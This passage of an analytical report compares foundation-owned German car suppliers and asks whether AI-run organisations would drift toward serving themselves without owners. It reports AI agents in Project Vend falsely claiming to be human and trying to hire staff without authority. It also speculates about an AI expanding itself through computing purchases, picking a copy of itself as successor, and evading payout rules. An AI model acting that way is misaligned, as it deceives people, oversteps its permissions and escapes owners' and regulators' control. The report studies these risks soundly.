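Bosch bought its way into another market while its main one was shrinking, much as Jensen described the American oil industry doing. The division that took over the new business earned 0.5 per cent of sales in 2025, down from 4.9 per cent, although Bosch's *Strategy 2030* attributes much of the fall to the one-off costs of buying and selling businesses. It will take several years to see whether the price was reasonable.

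The purchase differs from those of the oil companies in two ways. First, Bosch already made heating systems and heat pumps, so it had some knowledge of the business. Hartung argued that heating and cooling are merging as both become electric, and that a manufacturer needs to sell both worldwide. Second, Bosch had to borrow, and Jensen regarded borrowing as a useful discipline.

Lenders now watch Bosch more closely. The rating agencies Standard & Poor's and Fitch both gave it an A in February 2026, but Fitch added a negative outlook, a warning that it might lower the rating. Berliner Zeitung's *Bosch zieht die Reißleine* notes that Bosch considers an A-range rating important for raising money. The company also decided to publish half-year group accounts for the first time, to make it easier to issue bonds during the year. Borrowing has thus given lenders some of the information and influence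 that shareholders would have, but lenders use it to protect their loans and have no reason to care whether Bosch misses a good opportunity.

In 2024 Hartung said that Bosch needed to open parts of itself to the stock market because American technology companies had far more money to spend, but he ruled out listing the whole group, according to Die Presse's *Bosch-Chef*. He also wanted a margin of 7 per cent by 2026. Bosch has since postponed this target to 2027, according to S&P Global's *Bosch's 2025 sales rise marginally to €91 billion*. In the first half of 2026 its operating profit fell from €2.3 billion to €2.2 billion, or about 4.7 per cent of sales, and most of its growth came from acquisitions.

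Fischer's reorganisation makes a partial listing easier. The plan, announced in October 2026, will move the car-parts business and several internal services into wholly owned subsidiaries. These will start work in August 2027 and take over about 62,500 employees. *Bosch ordnet Konzernstruktur neu* (Wissenbach, 2026) reports that the parent company will keep only its headquarters and research, with just over 3,000 people. Bosch says it has no plans to sell anything, but Fischer said the new structure would create room for partnerships (quoted in dpa-AFX, *Bosch ordnet Konzern neu*), and Berliner Zeitung points out that a separate company is easier to sell or share.

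The works council's main demand was that employees should not be worse off because of the changes. Their contracts and pay will stay the same, and a spokesman said the reorganisation would not bring further cuts. In an interview two weeks before announcing it, however, Fischer had acknowledged that Bosch would have to reduce its capacity further, above all in its European car business. He also promised to choose, by mid-2027, eight fields in which Bosch would grow, partly through acquisitions, and mentioned robotics, medical technology and quantum technology (dpa-AFX, *Neuer Chef Fischer will Bosch schneller und dezentraler machen*, 2026). These fields are much further from car parts than heating is, so they will be a harder test of whether the trust company can refuse a bad purchase.

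Industriemagazin doubts that Bosch has been as patient as its ownership allows. It criticises the company for deciding in 2018 not to manufacture battery cells, which left Europe dependent on Asian suppliers, and for failing to establish its own software platform for cars. A patient owner could have paid for a battery business through years of losses. But Northvolt, the Swedish company that tried to make battery cells in Europe on a large scale, went bankrupt in 2025, so staying out may have been the more careful use of money that nobody at the trust company owned.

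### ZF, Mahle, Continental and Schaeffler

ZF makes gearboxes, brakes and steering systems in Friedrichshafen. The Zeppelin Foundation owns almost 94 per cent of it, and the city administers the foundation. The airship builder Count Zeppelin had arranged for the city to receive the foundation's assets if it could no longer pursue its original purpose. Friedrichshafen's mayor sits on ZF's supervisory board, and residents can vote the mayor out. Unlike Bosch, ZF therefore has a controller who answers to outsiders, but these are voters who want local jobs and services rather than investors seeking profits.

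Mahle, which makes engine parts and cooling systems, has an ownership structure closer to Bosch's. Its charitable foundation owns 99.9 per cent of the capital but has no votes, and a small association holds the other 0.1 per cent and all the votes.

| Company | Control | Job cuts announced in 2024 and 2025 | Large deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZF | Foundation that the city administers | 11,000 to 14,000 in Germany by 2028 | TRW (2015), Wabco (2020) |
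| Mahle | Association linked to its foundation | About 1,000, mainly in administration | Behr (majority in 2013) |
| Continental | Listed; Schaeffler family holds about 46% | 7,150 worldwide, then another 3,000 in research and development | Separated its car-parts business in 2025 |
| Schaeffler | Listed; family controls it | 4,700 in Europe, including 2,800 in Germany | Vitesco (2024) |

None of this suggests that foundations shield employees. ZF announced cuts of up to about a quarter of its German workforce, an even larger share than at Bosch, while Schaeffler's cuts were about 4 per cent of its staff worldwide. The comparison is crude because the companies announced their cuts at different times and some had already made earlier ones, but it fits Draheim and Franke's German findings on job protection better than the international findings.

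Dividends differ more clearly. For 2024, Continental paid out about 43 per cent of its profit (€2.50 a share, or about €500 million), while Bosch paid out 14 per cent. Bosch was not unusual in paying a dividend for a loss-making year, since Schaeffler paid one for 2024 despite losing more than €600 million. Investment is harder to compare because Continental's large tyre business needs much less research than electronics do.

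ZF has borrowed more heavily than the usual picture of cautious foundation ownership would suggest. It ended 2024 with net debt of more than €10 billion, over twice as much as Schaeffler, and a loss of about €1 billion. Much of the debt came from buying two American companies, the safety-equipment maker TRW for about $12 billion and the truck-brake maker Wabco for more than $7 billion. ZF was trying to become large enough to supply complete systems for electric and self-driving cars. When interest rates rose and demand for electric cars fell short of expectations, it had to pay interest with money it needed for new products.

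ZF's debt may come from the same limits that make other foundations cautious. A foundation that wants to keep control cannot let its company issue many new shares, and a city of about 60,000 people cannot put in billions of its own. The company must therefore grow slowly, save up first, or borrow. Most foundation-owned companies choose one of the first two. Foundation ownership did not make ZF's managers less ambitious, though, and ZF borrowed. When the plan went wrong, it had no rich owner to turn to.

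The city tried to restrain them for a time. Stefan Sommer, the chief executive who bought TRW, left in 2017 after a dispute with the foundation's representatives over strategy. ZF bought Wabco anyway three years later, under his successor. The mayor's resistance shows that a public controller can object to an expensive acquisition, but a city that depends on the company for jobs and on its dividends for public projects has its own interests, which can conflict with each other.

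ZF's record counts less heavily against foundation ownership because suppliers with other types of owner took similar gambles. Continental borrowed heavily in 2007 to buy Siemens's car-electronics business for €11.4 billion. A year later the Schaeffler family bid for Continental just before share prices crashed, and was left with debts that nearly ruined it. An investor-owned company, a family and a city's foundation all made the same kind of mistake within about fifteen years, which suggests that the industry's belief in size was more to blame than any type of owner.

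That history also undermines the comparison, because Continental has had the same dominant shareholder as Schaeffler since the family's takeover. The two are therefore not independent examples, and the group has no large German supplier with widely scattered shareholders. The companies also sell different products. Bosch sells power tools and washing machines, which can support it when car sales fall, while ZF depends almost entirely on vehicles.

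Five companies are too few to estimate an average effect of ownership, and the two largest foundation-owned ones, Bosch and ZF, differ from each other in debt at least as much as either differs from its rivals. But the five are enough to show that foundation ownership does not reliably prevent heavy borrowing, and that foundation-owned companies make deep job cuts when sales disappoint.

Ownership probably made the most difference to what happened to the struggling businesses. Continental listed its car-parts division separately on the stock market as Aumovio in September 2025 and gave the new shares to its own shareholders, who could keep or sell them. Bosch is also turning its car-parts division into a separate company but will keep full ownership. Robert Bosch's will requires the trust company to protect the firm's financial independence, and nobody who would gain from a break-up has enough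 votes to demand one.

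## What the record implies for organisations run by AI

The partners in Bosch's trust company answer to no owner, but they grow old and have reputations to lose. Software making the same decisions would not face those pressures. The hypothesis to test is that an organisation run by AI would direct its resources to its own growth if no owner could correct it.

In this section, an organisation is run by AI if AI makes the decisions that a foundation's board and a company's managers make now, such as which projects to fund, whom to hire and how much profit to pay out. If a human board could still overrule and replace the AI, the organisation would be a foundation-owned company with AI managers, and the record would apply to it fairly directly. The record is harder to apply if nobody can overrule or replace the AI.

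### Who expects AI to serve itself

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this expectation. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and customers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and people's influence with them. Institutions could then grow without needing people to do well. At the extreme, almost all economic activity might go to AI operations, such as vast computing centres serving goals that mean nothing to people. The paper adds that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves".

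This can happen without any AI seeking power. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to companies that hand decisions to AI, and investors would move their money accordingly. In this account owners speed up the process, whereas in agency theory they stop an organisation from serving itself. Well-run companies without owners therefore test the narrower idea that an organisation needs an owner to keep it to its purpose, and they do not contradict Kulveit and colleagues.

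The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of several gradual scenarios including this one, points out that they combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a slow loss of human power. If progress stalled, companies would still need employees, who would keep much of their influence.

Several legal scholars compare industrial foundations with companies that develop AI but are run by people. OpenAI is the main example. Its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has a self-appointing board and holds a stake that Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) puts at about $130 billion. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, report that this is 26 per cent of the business, that the foundation can appoint and remove every director, and that its safety committee can halt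 the release of a model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) likens the foundation to the owners of Novo Nordisk, IKEA and Carlsberg, since it can now spend profits from the business on charity. Fried and Reiter find the comparison misleading because, they argue, the bodies that control Novo Nordisk and Hershey want profits, as other shareholders do, whereas OpenAI's foundation must ensure that AI benefits humanity, even at investors' expense. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently in part over safety. He soon returned, and all but one of the original directors left. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* sees his return as a sign that an investor and the staff may already have pulled OpenAI away from its purpose. This debate is about whether people can hold a company to a purpose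 under pressure from investors. For a company run by AI, the question is instead whether the AI would keep to the purpose when nobody could put pressure on it.

Neither these scholars nor Kulveit and colleagues ask what foundation-owned companies imply for organisations that AI runs, so that analogy is this report's own.

### Waste, self-enrichment and self-expansion

The people or software in charge of an ownerless organisation may be incompetent, enrich themselves, or expand it for the sake of expansion. Profitability is mainly evidence about their competence.

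Foundation-owned companies are most convincing as a counterexample on the question of competence. They have not shown the general waste that agency theory predicts, although results are weaker among small Danish companies and in Germany. A controller apparently does not need a share of the profits to supervise a company adequately. An AI would have no share of the profits either, so this removes one reason to expect AI-run organisations to be badly run.

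The record on self-enrichment is also good, partly because of the law. Directors' fees are modest, and Hansmann and Thomsen write that Danish regulators have rarely stepped in to lower them. But Eldar and Ørberg, in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, describe a Danish foundation that spent all its income on a holiday house used mainly by its own board members. The board sold the house after the regulator intervened. An AI has no use for a holiday house, so it could easily obey the rule against paying surplus to insiders. But the rule would achieve little, because an organisation could still keep its surplus and grow.

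The expectation about AI is that it will pursue self-expansion, and the history of foundations is less comforting on this point. A Danish government survey found that 64.4 per cent of the country's enterprise foundations distributed nothing in 1982, and that 78 per cent of the income they earned that year went to strengthening their own finances and businesses. Eldar and Ørberg report that before the tax law of 1969, American foundations also often put off their giving indefinitely, and some reinvested profits in businesses that had no obvious need of the money.

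The survey covers a single year, and many charters put the company first. High inflation in the early 1980s also forced foundations to retain more just to preserve their capital. Still, most industrial foundations also have charitable purposes, and nearly two-thirds of them gave nothing.

Denmark passed a new law on foundations in 1984, and its regulators have since ordered boards to part with money. One foundation had gone years without a distribution despite large profits, and explained that fierce competition forced it to consolidate. The regulators looked at its surpluses and told it to start paying. In another case, a company passed only 6 per cent of its surplus to the foundation that owned it, and half of that went to the foundation's purposes:

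0.06 × 0.5 = 3%

The foundation pointed to the company's investments and to gifts the company had made directly. The regulators replied that the foundation should have used its votes to get a larger dividend.

Eldar and Ørberg think such rules have largely solved the problem of foundations that give nothing away. If so, the modern record shows how ownerless boards behave when a regulator can order them to give money away. Almost all the profitability studies cover years after 1984, so they can't show what the same boards would have done without that supervision.

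Some controllers are willing to give up their companies without being ordered to. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, sold its drug company, Wellcome plc, in the face of strong competition, and Hershey's trustees tried to sell their company. The controllers of Novo Nordisk and Bosch accepted thousands of job cuts. A board that put size above everything else would not have made these decisions.

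The counterexample is also limited because most foundations can pursue their purposes with money, so a profitable company serves both the foundation and the other shareholders. Fried and Reiter examine the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where purpose and profit conflicted. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it let a self-appointing board protect the company's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about twenty years. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence, because it thought sales there violated the mission. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, then gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream.

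The directors harmed the owner and got the opposite of what they wanted, though they had neither stolen from the company nor tried to enlarge it. Fried and Reiter know of only two companies whose investors could not dismiss such guardians, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, so nobody can say how often this happens. The case matters for AI because whoever sets up an AI-run organisation might well give it a broad social purpose, and Novo Nordisk's profits are little evidence of how an ownerless controller would interpret one.

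### How little a low payout tells us

Low payouts are weak evidence of self-expansion, because both the pessimistic and the optimistic theories predict them. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence by dividing the chance of seeing it if one explanation is true by the chance of seeing it if the other is true.

Suppose we start with even odds that a board is expanding its company for its own sake. Suppose also that 90 per cent of such boards pay out little, and that 75 per cent of faithful boards do too, because their charters tell them to secure the company first. Then:

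0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2

The odds move from 1:1 to 1.2:1, which raises the probability of self-expansion from 50 to about 55 per cent. The table applies the same method to other evidence. The percentages in its second and third columns are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Chance if the board is self-expanding | Chance if the board is faithful | Likelihood ratio | Probability of self-expansion afterwards |
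|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low payout | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| High payout | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | 29% |
| Ordinary profitability | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 43% |
| Retained profits earn too little for ten years | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| Board shrinks the company while profits are rising | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |

On these numbers, a high payout is much more informative than a low one, because it is harder to explain if the board wants growth. Bosch's larger dividend in a loss-making year is therefore better evidence than its many years of small dividends, and Novo Nordisk's job cuts, announced while profits were still growing, are better still.

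After the first year or two, further years of low payouts add almost no evidence, because the same charter and much the same board produced them all. Counting ten years separately would multiply even odds by 1.2 ten times, giving about 6.2 to 1, or 86 per cent, which overstates the evidence.

We could probably learn even less from the payouts of an AI-run company. A foundation-owned company records its directors' fees and its factories separately, so an outsider can see which is growing. In an AI-run company, buying computing power would be an ordinary way to raise output as well as the way the AI expanded itself, so even a faithful AI would have good business reasons to do it. If the two chances in the first row were 95 and 90 per cent, a low payout would move the probability only from 50 to 51 per cent. Outsiders would need to know what the additional computing power earned and whom its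 output served.

### Shops that AI agents have run

Experiments with AI in charge of real businesses began recently and on a very small scale. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, the AI developer Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which began by describing the model as the owner of a vending machine. Its task was to "generate profits", and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

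The agent, which Anthropic named Claudius, lost money. Employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports better results with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent, Claudius, also got software to track customers and stock, a web browser to compare suppliers, and instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business grew to sites in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the trial went on. Anthropic thinks making the agent follow procedures was among the most useful changes. But Anthropic changed many things at once, and its employees also grew tired of haggling, so the trial cannot show how much each change contributed.

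Anthropic in effect tested supervision when it added a second agent as chief executive, with the power to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic suspects that the business improved in spite of the chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

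The agents also missed legal limits. They were about to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance when an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. An employee also persuaded Claudius, with no evidence, that a vote had made a colleague its chief executive.

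These failures are almost the opposite of self-expansion. Claudius kept giving money away, which Anthropic attributes to training the model to be helpful. The only hint of a tendency to seek growth is in the chief executive agent's messages, one of which set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and ended with "Build the empire". That message is very weak evidence of one, because Anthropic had added the agent to put pressure on Claudius and such motivational language is common in business writing.

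Outsiders found similar weaknesses. When Anthropic and Andon Labs put a vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, people there quickly manipulated the agent running it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

In 2026 Andon Labs let an AI agent called Luna run a shop in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease on the shop and told Luna to "do whatever it wanted with it", according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna designed the shop, advertised for staff and interviewed them by phone. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles stock, prices and suppliers, while human employees greet customers and fill the shelves. Luna also bought too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg Government's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many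 Candles* (2026). One of Andon Labs' founders told Leib (2026), in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, that the company wants to learn how AI models behave in situations it expects to become common.

All of these businesses had owners. At Anthropic's shop, people set the goal, approved every purchase and took control back when the agents went wrong. Andon Labs holds the lease on Luna's shop and can end the experiment. The trials provide some evidence about competence, although newer models have already replaced the ones in Project Vend. They provide almost no evidence about drift, because the owners could intervene and a small shop that has only just stopped losing money has no surplus to hoard.

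In a better test, researchers would give an AI agent a business that already earned a steady profit, a charity to support and the freedom to choose how much of the profit to keep. They could then see whether the agent stopped retaining money once the business was secure. They would need to run the test for a long time and compare the agent with human managers who had the same instructions.

### Which restraints would remain

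Foundation-owned companies have no ultimate owner, but many people and institutions still restrain them. If those restraints explain the companies' good record, the record is weak evidence about an organisation without them.

| Restraint | How it works in foundation-owned companies | If AI made the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Directors who ruin a famous company must live with it | Weaker, unless the AI's developer takes the blame |
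| Retirement and replacement | New members bring new views | Weaker if the AI picks its successor, stronger if people can replace it |
| Charter | Sets the purpose and some firm rules | Stronger for firm rules, uncertain for matters of judgement |
| Staff | Works councils, unions and elected directors can object | Weaker as AI takes over their jobs |
| Customers | They can buy elsewhere | Remains while people do the buying |
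| Competitors | They punish high costs and poor products | Remains, but does not limit growth |
| Minority shareholders | They complain, and the share price gives warning | Remains only if the company wants outside money |
| Courts and regulators | They can enforce the charter and order payouts | Remains in law, but inspectors may struggle to keep up |

Hansmann and Thomsen's preferred explanation for the companies' success is that directors see themselves as stand-ins for the founder. This could count for or against AI control. An instruction can give an AI that role in one sentence. Project Vend told Claudius that it owned the shop, but Claudius still sold goods at a loss. Its training seems to have mattered more than being told it was the owner. If developers could train an AI to care about a founder's purpose, it might pursue that purpose more consistently than a board whose members never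 met the founder. But if the training went slightly wrong, there would be no colleague with a different background to notice the error.

Term limits, such as those at Novo Nordisk's foundation, matter because they regularly bring in people who did not make the old decisions. An AI that chose its own successor might choose a copy of itself, and in Project Vend a copy serving as chief executive supervised poorly. The Danish savings banks had a similar problem, because their boards picked most of their own supervisors. But if a person has the authority to replace an AI, the change could be much quicker than at Novo Nordisk, where the foundation spent months negotiating with a board that disagreed.

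A charter would not necessarily stop an AI from expanding the organisation it runs. At Novo Nordisk's foundation, human directors judge when the reserves are large enough, under some pressure from people who want grants. An AI that read the same charter literally could keep adding to the reserves forever without breaking a rule.

Employees are the restraint that Kulveit and colleagues most expect to weaken. They argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers, and that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to provide them. The same reasoning applies to companies. Bosch negotiated its job cuts site by site with workers it still needed. Luna hired staff because it could not stack shelves, and it would have less reason to listen to them if robots could.

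Customers would keep their power for longer, since even a fully automated company has to sell to someone. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to choose more of what companies and consumers buy, and people to have less to spend as wages fall. Companies might then earn a growing share of their income by selling to one another's software.

Competition would still hurt wasteful organisations, but it can favour those that keep their money. In the earlier example of a thrifty and a generous company with equal returns, the thrifty one is about 2.5 times as large as the other after 33 years. If returns held up, organisations that paid out little would gradually fill the market, whatever their motives. Danish foundation-owned companies do not seem to have used this advantage, partly because their foundations disliked borrowing and issuing shares. An AI would not necessarily share that reluctance.

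Founding documents can let minority shareholders act against those who control a company. Fried and Reiter describe a clause at Anthropic that lets a large enough majority of investors dismiss the guardians of the company's mission. A founder could include a similar clause that let outsiders replace an AI. It would protect against waste and runaway growth, but it would also let investors remove an AI that was faithfully pursuing a purpose they found too expensive.

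That leaves regulators, and the Danish survey of 1982 suggests that they matter most for self-expansion. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could oversee AI closely, because it would work too fast and at too large a scale. A payout rule avoids some of this difficulty, since an inspector can compare a surplus with a distribution without understanding the decisions behind them. American law already requires private foundations to distribute at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. An organisation that earned 8 per cent a year on its assets and retained everything would be almost 13 times as large after 33 years. Under the 5 per cent rule, it would grow by about 3 per cent a year and be less than three times as large.

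An organisation could satisfy such a rule whether its purpose was good or bad, and an AI might satisfy it by paying other AI-run organisations. The rule would also need a government willing to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that willingness to weaken too, as companies grow rich enough to shape policy and governments come to depend on AI for their revenue.
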